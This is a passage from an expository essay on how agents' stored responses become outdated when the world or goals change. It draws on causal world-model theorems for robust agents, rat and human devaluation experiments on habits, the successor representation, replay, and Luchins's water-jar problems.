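where $f$ ranges over the four moves, $T$ is the end of the game and $u$ is the score. The equation on the left is a Bellman equation, the standard rule linking a situation's value to the values of the situations that can follow it. From 23, for example, the player can get to 23, 25, 22 or 70. The entry for 23 must therefore equal the highest of the entries for those four numbers one turn later.

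If the equation fails anywhere, something has corrupted the table. If it holds everywhere and the last column contains the right scores, every entry is right, and the player can play optimally by always moving to the highest-valued number. Small local checks can therefore verify the whole table. Wentworth notes that he leaves out chance and approximation, and a learned value function will usually satisfy the equation only roughly.

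The check is much less useful when the game changes. Suppose the score is the final number. With one move left, 97 is worth 99, because the player can add 2. If "add 2" is removed from the game, the remaining moves turn 97 into 97, 96 and 97, so its true value is 97. The old entry of 99 still passes the old check, because it equals the highest of the old entries for 97, 99, 96 and 97. Every other entry in the table passes too, because the entries are still consistent with one another under the old rules.

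The stale values also mislead the player long before the last move. With five moves left, the old table gives 31 a value of 99, which the player could once reach through 94, 93, 95 and 97. A player who trusts the table still moves from 31 to 94, then down to 93 to prepare for a climb that is no longer possible, and ends the game at 93. Staying at 94 would have given the best result now possible from 31.

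If the player repeats the check with the new list of moves, the error at 97 shows up immediately, but the player must first know that a move has gone. Inspecting the table can't reveal this. The same table was right yesterday and is wrong today, so any test of the table alone would give the same result on both days. The check also can't detect a change of goal, because the score appears only in the last column and the relations between earlier columns are the same for any score. An agent therefore needs new information from outside its store to detect that its stored answers are out of date.

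### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024) concluded in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that learns that conditions have changed can respond well only if it has already learned a causal model. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. It can predict what will happen if something forces a variable to take a new value, while a record of which values tend to occur together cannot do this in general.

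In their setting, the environment consists of variables with finitely many values. The agent may observe some of them, makes one decision and receives a payoff $U$ that depends on its decision and on the environment. A shift $\sigma$ changes variables by rules that look only at each variable's own value, for example by fixing it, flipping it or adding a constant. A shift can also be a mixture, which applies one such change with some probability and another otherwise, and it can hide some of the agent's observations. The agent knows which shift has occurred and uses the policy $\pi_\sigma$, which satisfies a regret bound if

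$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta,$$

where $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best policy under that shift. In words, the agent never falls more than $\delta$ short of the best average payoff available to it.

Richens and Everitt proved that if the bound holds for all these shifts, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The model is exact when $\delta = 0$. For small $\delta$, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and it may omit weak influences.

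The proof assumes that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the payoff, just as a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. It also assumes that the best policy differs between some conditions, since otherwise a single stored response would always be right. There are exceptions, but they require such exact coincidences that a randomly drawn environment has no chance of meeting them. For example, a variable might change how widely another varies without changing the average payoff of any decision.

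A small invented case shows how choices can reveal probabilities. Option A pays 1 if a hidden variable $Y$ equals 1, and option B pays 1 if $Y$ equals 0. We tell the agent that something will force $Y$ to 0 with probability $q$ and otherwise leave it alone. A then pays with probability $(1-q)\,P(Y{=}1)$, so the agent should prefer A as long as this exceeds one half. We raise $q$ from zero and watch. If an optimal agent switches from A to B at $q = 1/3$, then

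$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) P(Y{=}1) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(Y{=}1) = 0.75.$$

The agent never reported a probability, and we never saw $Y$. If the agent's choices were not perfect but had regret of at most 0.05, it could switch anywhere between about $q = 0.30$ and $q = 0.37$, and our estimate would lie between 0.71 and 0.79. Doubling the regret bound roughly doubles the width of the range of possible estimates.

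To test whether another variable, $X$, influences $Y$, we repeat the procedure while a shift holds $X$ at a fixed value. Suppose the agent switches at $q = 1/6$ when $X$ is held at 0 and at $q = 3/8$ when $X$ is held at 1. Then the probability that $Y$ equals 1 is 0.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so $X$ influences $Y$. If $Y$ influenced $X$ instead, holding $X$ fixed would not change $Y$, and the agent would switch at the same point both times, even though the two variables are correlated. The full proof works backwards from the payoff in this way, one variable at a time, until it recovers the whole network.

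The theorem's contrapositive implies that an agent whose stored responses do not contain an approximate causal model falls short by more than $\delta$ under at least one shift in this large class. We can't tell from the theorem which shift that is, or whether the agent will ever encounter it.

More data of the same kind may not fix the problem. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that learns from pairs of features and labels. With enough pairs, it can learn exactly how often each combination occurs, but those frequencies are generally compatible with either features causing labels or labels causing features. Suppose a system learns from records of a disease and its symptom, then moves to a ward where everyone has taken a drug that suppresses the symptom. It should stop treating the symptom's absence as evidence against the disease, but it can't work this out from the frequencies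 without further assumptions or some data from the new ward.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the agent knows about the shift. Richens and Everitt point out that this assumption makes their conclusion stronger, since an agent that copes without the information could also cope with it by ignoring it. The causal model is therefore necessary in both cases, but the agent still needs some way to learn about the shift.

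Stored responses can also be robust. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which describes how much information the policy contains, not how the agent makes its choices. A list of the better option in the A-or-B game for every $q$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 has 101 entries and contains no model in any ordinary sense. Yet the better option changes between $q = 0.33$ and $q = 0.34$, so $P(Y{=}1)$ must be between 0.746 and 0.758. An agent that looks up its choices in this list meets the regret bound at every listed $q$ without reasoning. Amortized optimization, which learns a function from situations to answers in advance, could meet the bound in the same way if its training covered the shifts well enough.

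Ginsberg's objection applies here too. A shift can leave a yes-or-no variable alone, flip it, fix it at yes or fix it at no. With four options each, 15 variables allow $4^{15}$ combinations, again 1,073,741,824, not counting mixtures. A causal model of the same 15 variables needs at most 60 probabilities if each variable has no more than two direct causes. It is the kind of compressed plan Schoppers wanted, and it withstands these shifts because it stores each mechanism separately. When the bridge closes, one piece of the model changes and the rest remains valid.

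Using a model saves memory, but the agent still has to compute what to do. The general planning problem that Jonsson and Backstrom discuss is PSPACE-complete even when the planner starts with an exact model. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a fast method for solving them. The agent in the theorem has no time limit, but a bounded agent might have all the information it needs to respond well to the closed bridge and still fail to work out a response before it has to turn left or right.

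The list of shifts also leaves out changes to the agent's payoff and changes that add new variables, such as the opening of a road that didn't exist when the agent was learning. However, Richens and Everitt also show that a good causal model is enough to find good policies for other payoffs over the same variables. The original theorem excludes agents whose actions alter the environment, which rules out most robots. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan removed this restriction in 2025 and extended the result to sequences of decisions.

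### Many goals in one world

An agent may also have to pursue new goals while the world stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem for this case. Their agent sees the full state of its environment, and each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest probability possible. Its choices then determine the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

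$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again relies on a switching point. We offer the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to try an action 100 times, but one requires a certain result at most $k$ times and the other requires it more than $k$ times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the goals. If the true probability of the result is 0.75, an optimal agent picks "more than $k$" for low values of $k$ and switches to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches 75. We can infer the probability from the value of $k$ at which the agent switches.

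With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula allows an error of 0.24 for goals with 11 subgoals and 0.075 for goals with 101. Agents that can carry out longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate models. The guarantee is weak for rare events, and the changes that make stored responses stale are often rare. If an event happens once in a hundred tries, the bound at 101 subgoals is about 0.015, which is larger than the event's probability, so the agent may choose as it would if the event never happened.

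An agent that stores good responses to immediate goals need not contain a world model. Richens and colleagues showed that even if an agent is optimal at every goal it must reach in a single step, its choices give no useful bound on the probabilities of outcomes. The choices show which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is to work.

The theorem assumes that the environment's probabilities never change. It therefore explains how an agent can cope with new goals in a familiar environment, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will cope if the environment changes. The agent's model can itself become outdated or prove brittle.

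*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose at random. It also reduced the number of goals at which the agent must be competent. For agents that randomize, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because on the either-or goals an agent that flips a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we can learn nothing from its choices.

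### Agents that must notice the change themselves

All these theorems assume that the agent is told which goal or shift it faces. Yamin and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their agent sees only its own history and keeps a memory of it. Suppose that two versions of the world look identical at some point that every good policy passes through, but require different actions there. They proved that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both versions must reach that point with a different memory in each. If its memories were the same, it would choose the same way in both versions and be wrong in at least one.

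This is the missing-input problem again, with the condition $c$ left out of the key. The theorem requires the memory only to distinguish conditions that call for different actions, not to contain a full model of the world. To derive a model of what each action does next, Yamin and colleagues needed the stronger assumption that the memory contains enough information to predict success at a rich set of extra test goals.

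ForkWorld is a small grid world used to test the idea. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the episodes, the controls for up and down are swapped without warning. Every agent was a neural network that learned values for actions, and each type was trained eight times, for 5,000 episodes each time.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
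| No memory | 0.19 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 0.88 |
| Recurrent memory of states | 0.75 |
| Recurrent memory of states and actions | 0.78 |
| No memory, but told which controls apply | 1.00 |
| Recurrent memory, and told which controls apply | 0.78 |

Always making the same choice at the fork would succeed half the time. The agent without memory did much worse, because training kept pushing the same stored value in opposite directions, and the agent often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. The recurrent agents' shortfall is weak evidence of how hard the swap is to detect. Training difficulties probably explain much of that shortfall, since the recurrent agent that was told about the controls did no better than the others.

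Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a simple classifier could predict from an agent's internal state which controls were in force. When the agents first reached the fork, the classifier was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. After an agent had entered an arm and come back, accuracy was between 97% and 100% for the agents with memory and 50% for the one without.

The low figure at the first visit is not the agents' fault, because nothing in the corridor shows whether the controls are swapped. The theorem compares the agent with one that already knows whether they are, and no agent without that knowledge can meet a strict version of this standard on its first visit. A wrong first guess therefore reflects ignorance, and the agent would be brittle only if it repeated the guess after seeing the result.

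An agent that has to find out what changed while it acts can keep a list of possible shifts and update the probability of each as evidence comes in. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) worked out how to plan this way in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*. (A POMDP is a standard model of decisions by an agent that can't see the full state of its environment.) The agent tracks the state of the world and the shift together, because each observation gives evidence about both. Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that the best achievable value is still a convex function made up of flat pieces, as it is without shifts, so existing planning methods still apply. But the number of pieces can grow very fast, so planning can still take a lot of computation. The agent must also start with a causal model and a set of shifts that includes the real one.

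Even then, the evidence may not show which shift occurred. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that starts to come up heads three times in four. Something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or it may be turning every tail into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both produce the same frequencies, so no number of tosses will distinguish them. The difference doesn't matter for bets on this coin, but it does if somebody swaps in a coin with two heads. The first kind of interference would then always give heads, while the second would give heads only half the time.

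## Experiments on habits in rats and people

An animal may know that conditions have changed and still behave as before. Psychologists use a revaluation test to find out whether it is relying on a stored response. After training, they change the value of an outcome or the path to it. They let the animal learn about the change without practising a new response, then check whether its behaviour adjusts immediately. If it doesn't, ignorance of the change is probably not the reason.

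### Pressing a lever for food that causes illness

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the best-known version of this experiment around 1980. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removes the lever, gives the rat the same food, and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so it comes to dislike the food. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers anything. A rat that presses to get the food should now press less than a rat that still likes the food. If the lever simply triggers pressing, the two should press equally often.

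The final test has to take place without food. If pressing still produced food, a rat acting on habit would taste it, dislike it and learn to stop, and the experimenter couldn't tell this learning from foresight. Adams and Dickinson also checked that illness alone didn't reduce pressing. In experiments published in 1981, they gave rats one food for pressing and another for free. Rats averse to the earned food pressed less than rats averse to the free food, although both groups had been ill.

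Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes how Adams (1982) varied the length of training by letting some rats earn 100 rewards and others 500, one for each press. After 100 rewards, rats with an aversion to the food pressed significantly less than rats without it. After 500, the two groups pressed about equally. When the lever later delivered food again, the averse rats in both conditions pressed less than the others. The rats with long training had therefore learned to dislike the food but hadn't used this knowledge when deciding whether to press, which counts as brittleness.

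Long training involves more presses, more food and more days, and Adams tried to separate these. In one experiment, rats made about 500 presses for only 100 rewards. Those that did so within two days still adjusted when the food lost its value, while those that took ten days did not. In another experiment, some rats earned 100 rewards and some earned 500. A third group got free food, with the lever withdrawn, during the sessions when the 500-reward rats were working, and pressed for food mainly afterwards. The free-food rats had as many rewarded presses as the 100-reward rats but, unlike them, ignored their aversion to the food. Repetition alone therefore can't explain the habit, and time and familiarity with the food seem to matter too.

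Whether a rat forms a habit also depends on the rule that links pressing to food. On a ratio schedule, food arrives after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses faster eats more. On an interval schedule, a press earns food only once some time has passed since the last reward, so pressing faster gains little. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) gave rats two sessions of 30 rewards on either a ratio or an interval schedule. Rats on ratio schedules pressed less after the food lost its value, but rats on interval schedules did not. Comparisons between matched groups ruled out two other explanations for this result: how often a press produced food and how much time passed between rewards.

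All these tests change the animal's goal. In 1998, Dickinson and three colleagues instead changed the consequences of pressing a lever. Their rats first earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each of two levers. Sugar solution then began to arrive about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats with less training pressed that lever less than the other, while rats with more training did not distinguish between the two. Both levers still delivered pellets, and the rats had to discover the delay by experience, so we cannot separate slow learning from the persistence of an old response in this result.

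### When long training does not produce a habit

Other laboratories have found exceptions. Colwill and Rescorla reported in 1985 that rats still adjusted after extensive training, and in 1988 that long training made them more sensitive to the food's value. Their rats learned several actions and worked for more than one reward. Dickinson and colleagues suggested that switching between actions keeps the connection between pressing and eating noticeable, because food for an action stops whenever the rat does something else. This would also explain why interval schedules encourage habits, since a rat that presses steadily on such a schedule sees little connection between how much it presses and how much it eats.

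Behavior also does not always change simply from flexible to habitual with training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) tested rats after 2, 8 or 16 days on an interval schedule, with 10 or 11 rats in each group. Only the rats with 8 days of training adjusted. Those with 2 days may have failed because they had not yet connected the lever with a particular food, rather than because they had formed a habit. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), by contrast, rats adjusted after one session but had stopped adjusting by the sixth. In that experiment, a lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial, which gave the rats a conspicuous cue to press.

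Some of an animal's actions become habits and others don't, so it would be misleading to call the whole animal habitual. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) reports that mice with extended training kept pressing a lever for devalued food but licked less and checked the food tray less often.

Nelson found that rats form habits as their rate of pressing becomes steady, and that disrupting a settled routine can make their behavior flexible again. When the schedule or size of the reward changed late in training, rats adjusted to the food losing its value despite their long experience. The disruption seems to act as a general warning that the old response may not suit the new conditions, even though it gives no information about the food's value.

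### Two systems and their uncertainty

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains these results by proposing that the brain has both a model-free and a model-based system. The model-free system stores, or "caches", a number for each action in each situation, which estimates how much reward will eventually follow. The number for pressing the lever doesn't include the fact that the reward is a food pellet, so it stays the same when the rat comes to dislike pellets. The model-based system stores what each action leads to and works out a value when it needs one. It does this by following the chain from the lever to the pellet to how much the rat values pellets now.

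Evidence from brain damage supports the division. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn to press normally but remain sensitive to the food's value even after long training. Damage to the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex makes rats insensitive to it even after moderate training. Nelson also describes a 2003 experiment in which Coutureau and Killcross temporarily silenced the neighbouring infralimbic cortex in rats that already had a habit. The rats became sensitive to the food's value again, so they had evidently still known what pressing leads to, and the habit had only stopped that knowledge from affecting their behaviour.

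An animal with two systems needs some way of choosing between them when they disagree. Daw and colleagues proposed that it uses whichever value is less uncertain. Both systems' values are uncertain at first. Search makes better use of limited experience, because a single discovery about the food immediately affects the value of every action leading to it, whereas stored values are updated one step at a time, working back from the food. But Daw and colleagues assumed that each step of calculation in a search adds some error, while looking up a stored value adds almost none.

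Some invented numbers show how this could produce the pattern in the rats. Let $n$ be the amount of relevant experience with an action, and suppose the uncertainties are

$$u_{\text{stored}} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad u_{\text{search}} = \frac{0.25}{n} + 0.01k,$$

where $k$ is the number of steps from the action to the reward. Because the world may change, old trials gradually lose their relevance, so suppose that $n$ never rises above 50. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food. After 10 trials, its stored value has an uncertainty of 0.1 and search has 0.045, so search controls pressing. Once $n$ passes 37.5 the stored value is the more certain, and a habit takes over.

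Going to the food tray is only one step from the reward. The rat would use a stored value for that action only if $n$ exceeded 75, which it never does, so the action stays flexible. If the rat divides its time between two levers with different foods, each lever gets at most 25 trials' worth of relevant experience, and the rat keeps using search for both. It also keeps using search with one lever if the world changes so often that $n$ cannot exceed 30.

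The full model represents each value as a probability distribution and uses the spread as the measure of uncertainty. In simulations, Daw and colleagues found that long training made lever pressing insensitive to devaluation but left visits to the food tray sensitive. With two actions for two foods, both behaviors stayed sensitive. This qualitative pattern was already known, so the match shows that the account is coherent but doesn't test it much. They also admit that the evidence on tray visits was limited at the time. The later finding that mice keep adjusting their tray checks fits the account better than a theory in which repetition alone creates habits.

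This way of choosing between systems can leave a stale answer in control, because it compares how reliable each system should be given past experience and does not detect particular changes. Making the food unpleasant leaves the stored value as certain as before, since that value contains no information about the food. After a long stable period, the stored value therefore stays in control even though it is now wrong. But a change in the pressing task itself makes past experience with the lever less relevant, and the model predicts that this will favour search, which is roughly what Nelson saw.

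In Daw and colleagues' model, search loses control of behavior because it makes errors, regardless of its speed. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) proposes instead that search loses control because it takes time. This is closer to Russell and Wefald's rule, which also counts thinking time. If an animal is hurried but its search stays equally accurate, only the 2011 account should predict that it will become more habitual.

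### Storing where each state leads

An agent can also store something between a bare value and a full model. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores how often the agent expects to visit each later state when it starts from a given one. It keeps the rewards in a separate list. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) gives the mathematics, which in a simple form is

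$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

Here $M(s,s')$ is the expected number of visits to state $s'$ after starting in $s$, with later visits usually counting for less, and $R(s')$ is the reward in $s'$. The agent has followed the chain of states in advance, so it only has to multiply and add when it chooses. If a reward changes, the agent corrects one entry in $R$, which updates every value that depends on that entry.

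Suppose state 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, which has a reward of 10. State 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, which has a reward of 1. No other state has a reward, and we ignore the discount on later visits. After training, all three methods give state 1 a value of 10 and state 2 a value of 1, so an agent offered a choice between the two states picks state 1.

Next, either the rewards swap, so that state 5 is worth 1 and state 6 is worth 10, or the links swap, so that state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5. In both cases, the agent learns about the change by starting from states 3 and 4 several times. It doesn't return to states 1 and 2 until the test, when it must choose between them. State 2 is now the right choice, because it leads to a reward of 10 and state 1 leads to a reward of 1.

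An agent with stored values learns that state 3 is now worth 1 and state 4 is worth 10. It updates its values for states 1 and 2 only when it passes through those states, so those values haven't changed. It therefore picks state 1 and gets a reward of 1.

An agent with the successor representation handles the reward swap correctly. Its row for state 1 lists states 1, 3 and 5, and state 5 now has a reward of 1, so the value of state 1 falls to 1. The value of state 2 likewise rises to 10. But after the link swap, the agent has corrected only the rows for states 3 and 4. The row for state 1 still lists state 5, which is still worth 10, so the agent picks state 1.

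After the link swap, an agent that searches follows the new links in thought. It finds that the path from 1 to 3 to 6 leads to a reward of 1, and the path from 2 to 4 to 5 leads to a reward of 10.

| Method | Values of states 1 and 2 after the reward swap | Values of states 1 and 2 after the link swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 10 and 1 (wrong) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 (right) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
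| Search | 1 and 10 (right) | 1 and 10 (right) |

Every agent in this example has seen enough to work out the right answer, so the 9 points lost by a wrong choice are due entirely to brittleness. The example also shows that responses can be stored to different degrees. The successor representation is a stored response too, but it doesn't include the rewards, so a change in rewards can't make it outdated.

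However, the successor representation can lead the agent to choose wrongly even when only a reward changes, if the change calls for a different choice further along the path. This is because $M$ depends on the choices the agent expects to make. Suppose state 4 has a second exit, to a state 7 that was worth nothing during training, so the agent learned to go to state 6 instead. If state 7 is later worth 20, the best choice is to start at state 2. But the row for state 2 lists states 2, 4 and 6, so the successor representation still gives state 2 a value of 1.

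### How people do on the same test

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version of this test for people. Participants see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. They then see shorter sequences that begin with the second picture, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped. Finally, they say which of the original starting pictures they prefer. Researchers long took success after either swap as a sign of model-based choice.

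In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments and found that people adjusted more readily to a change in rewards than to a change in sequence. The successor representation predicts this difference. Stored values alone don't, because they would fail equally at both changes, and neither does perfect search, which would handle both equally well. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people's flexibility is partial and that their results point to "a subtler, more cognitive notion of habit", in which people store predictions about where things lead.

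A pure successor representation would fail completely after a change of sequence, so any success suggests that people also search, or repair what they have stored. Another possibility is that people search but learn about new links more slowly than about new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) compares its human data, partly from 130 low-risk drinkers, with a simulated agent of this kind. When it learns about rewards, the agent closes 90% of the gap between its old estimate and what it sees, but when it learns about links, it closes only 30%.

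In the six-state example, seeing the swapped rewards once would lower this agent's estimate for state 5 from 10 to 1.9 and raise its estimate for state 6 from 1 to 9.1, so it would switch to state 2 immediately. After seeing the swapped links once, it would still estimate that state 3 probably leads to state 5, so it would value state 1 at 7.3 and state 2 at 3.7 and make the wrong choice. After seeing them twice, it would value the two states at 5.41 and 5.59 and choose correctly by a narrow margin. An agent that always searches can therefore adapt faster to swapped rewards than to swapped links, as one with a successor representation does, if it has had little time to relearn. Experimenters can reduce this problem by giving people plenty of experience with the new links and asking them where each one leads before the final choice.

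### Does practice make people inflexible?

Psychologists have had trouble producing habits in the laboratory by training people for longer. Tricomi and colleagues reported the first success in 2009. Their 31 participants trained for either one day or three, pressing keys for M&Ms and Fritos corn chips when particular patterns appeared on a screen. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and went back to the keys for a test without rewards. People who had trained for one day pressed less for the snack they had eaten, but this drop was smaller in people who had trained for three days.

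de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then described five attempts to produce such an effect. In two of them, people pressed foot pedals to avoid a mild shock or an unpleasant noise, until the experimenter disconnected one of the electrodes or removed one of the earphones. In another, people earned points in several fictitious currencies, some of which became worthless in a "stock market crash". The last two repeated Tricomi's experiment with only small changes, one in New York and one in Amsterdam.

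The table gives a Bayes factor for each experiment. The factor is how many times more likely the results are under a model in which the amount of training doesn't affect flexibility than under one in which it does.

| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor against an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
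| Earning coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

Most people adjusted well. In the shock experiment, participants reduced their responses by 74% on average for the disconnected side and by 2% for the other. The noise experiment gives slight evidence for an effect of training, but its most practised group was no less flexible than its least practised one. The other three experiments give moderate evidence against an effect. de Wit and colleagues chose their group sizes to have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as Tricomi's, so they could have missed a smaller one.

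Several things could explain the difference from the 2009 result. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, and the stress may have weakened their deliberate control. The later participants also heard every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more food. In the original experiment, people heard this only on the first day, so those with one day of training had heard it shortly before the test and those with three days had not. The reminder alone could have made the one-day group look more flexible. The original experiment also had only 31 people, so its result may have been due to chance.

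The human tasks may also have been less likely to produce habits because nearly all of them mixed two actions, whereas habits in rats appear most reliably when the animal repeats a single action for a single food. Even in the snack experiments, where only one key worked at a time, the two keys alternated unpredictably. Participants may have practiced too little as well. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit (range 18 to 254).

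More fundamentally, the test measures only the balance between habit and deliberate control. Someone who keeps pressing for an unwanted snack may have a strong habit or weak deliberate control, and someone who stops may have no habit or may be suppressing one. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder did as well as healthy participants on the shock task after brief training but worse after more training. De Wit and colleagues suggest that both groups may have formed equally strong habits, which only the healthy participants could override.

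Time pressure should make habits harder to override. Hardwick and colleagues reported in 2019 that practised responses appear when people have to respond quickly, which fits the idea that people can have a habit that doesn't show in an unhurried test. But in a further test in the Amsterdam experiment, people saw each pattern for only 800 milliseconds and still pressed about 22 times out of 27 for the snack they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other. The length of training made no difference here either. People may be able to override a simple habit within 800 milliseconds.

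More recent experiments have had some success in producing habits through training. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) moved the task from the laboratory to a phone game. Longer training made players less sensitive to a drop in the value of a reward. More engaged players were more likely to stay flexible, although they got more practice and more rewards. Practice may therefore reduce flexibility mainly in people who have stopped paying attention.

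*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports that participants responded inflexibly after a single session of about an hour. However, the experimenters had to exclude about half the participants in the first version. In the next version, a penalty for wrong answers cut exclusions to about 30% but made the effect of training slightly less reliable. Nobody had yet compared the task with other habit tests or with people's habits in daily life. If the result holds up, it suggests that the earlier experiments failed more because participants were concentrating than because people need months to form a habit.

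It is also unclear whether a person's habit is a stored value of the kind Daw and colleagues describe. Researchers can use a separate task with two successive choices to estimate how much someone relies on model-free and model-based learning. de Wit and colleagues review studies in which more model-based people adjusted better to a loss of value, while the model-free estimate predicted nothing. In the phone experiment, people who relied more on model-free learning behaved more flexibly, and model-based learning was unrelated to flexibility, though this analysis was exploratory. These results are hard to reconcile, and neither set shows the link between model-free learning and habit that the theory predicts. A habit might store only the action to take in a situation, with no estimate of how good that action is.

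Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the existence of habits more clearly than it supports an effect of training on them. In one field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn in the cinema ate more of it there, even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit didn't predict how much they ate, so the cinema seems to have been part of the cue for the habit. But the study didn't assign anyone to acquire the habit, so people with strong habits may have differed from the others in other ways.

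The human experiments give good evidence that people store responses and sometimes use them when they know better, but much weaker evidence that repeating an action makes people inflexible regardless of the circumstances. Whether people use an old response seems to depend at least as much on attention, time and setting as on how much they have practiced it.

### Refreshing stored answers by replay

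An agent can update its stored values while it isn't acting, rather than relying on them as they are or searching at the moment of choice. In offline replay, it goes back over remembered steps and learns from them as if they were happening again.

After the reward swap, the agent with stored values has updated the value of state 3 to 1, but its value for state 1 is still 10. These values can't both be right if state 1 leads only to state 3, so the table fails the kind of consistency check that Wentworth described. When the agent replays its memory of going from state 1 to state 3, it moves the value of state 1 towards the value of state 3. It does the same for states 2 and 4.

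If each replay closes half the gap, the value of state 1 falls from 10 to 5.5, and the value of state 2 rises from 1 to 5.5. A second replay of each step brings them to 3.25 and 7.75. The agent now picks state 2, although it hasn't gone back to either starting state and does no search when it chooses. An agent that updates its stored values this way passes the revaluation test, so passing doesn't prove that an agent planned during the test.

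Replay can also correct a successor representation. After the link swap, the agent replays the step from 1 to 3 and rebuilds the row for state 1 from the corrected row for state 3. The row for state 1 then lists states 1, 3 and 6, and the value of state 1 drops to 1.

On long paths, the order of replay greatly affects how many steps the agent needs to correct its values. Suppose ten states lie in a line before the place where the change occurred, and each replayed step fully updates one state's value from the value of the next state. If the agent starts next to the change and works backwards, it corrects all ten values in ten steps. If it starts at the far end and works forwards, each ten-step pass corrects only one more value, so it needs ten passes, or a hundred steps.

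*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018) argues that people use replay in this way. In its task, 24 participants played a thief who chose between buildings and then made a further choice inside to get money. They later experienced a change at the second stage only, and the experimenters measured how much their first-stage choice shifted when they returned to it. Replay would explain how people can adjust that choice without working through the whole path when they make it. But the sample is small, and a shift could also come from search at the moment of choice, so the case for replay depends on evidence of brain activity between the second-stage change and the return to the first stage.

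Like a consistency check, replay can't reveal a change that the agent hasn't yet experienced or been told about. Replaying old memories can also undo a correction. After the link swap, a memory of going from state 3 to state 5 is out of date, and replaying it would push the value of state 3 back towards 10. The agent therefore has to favour recent memories or discard those that new experience contradicts.

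## Experiments on human problem solvers and trained experts

The habits in the previous experiments were mostly single actions, such as pressing a lever. People also store methods, which they apply to new problems of a familiar kind without working out an approach again. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed that people can learn such a method from a few practice problems and then fail at a problem that almost anyone without that practice can solve.

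### Luchins's water jars

Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars of known sizes. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes an example in which jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the solver needs exactly 100. The solver fills B, pours off enough to fill A, which leaves 106 units in B, and then pours off enough to fill C twice, which leaves 100. This method, B − A − 2C, solves all the practice problems.

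| Jars A, B and C | Target | What B − A − 2C gives | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

On the second problem, the practised method still works, but filling A and pouring off 3 units is shorter. On the third, only the short method works. Luchins called the tendency to continue with the practised method *Einstellung*, a German word usually translated in this context as "mental set".

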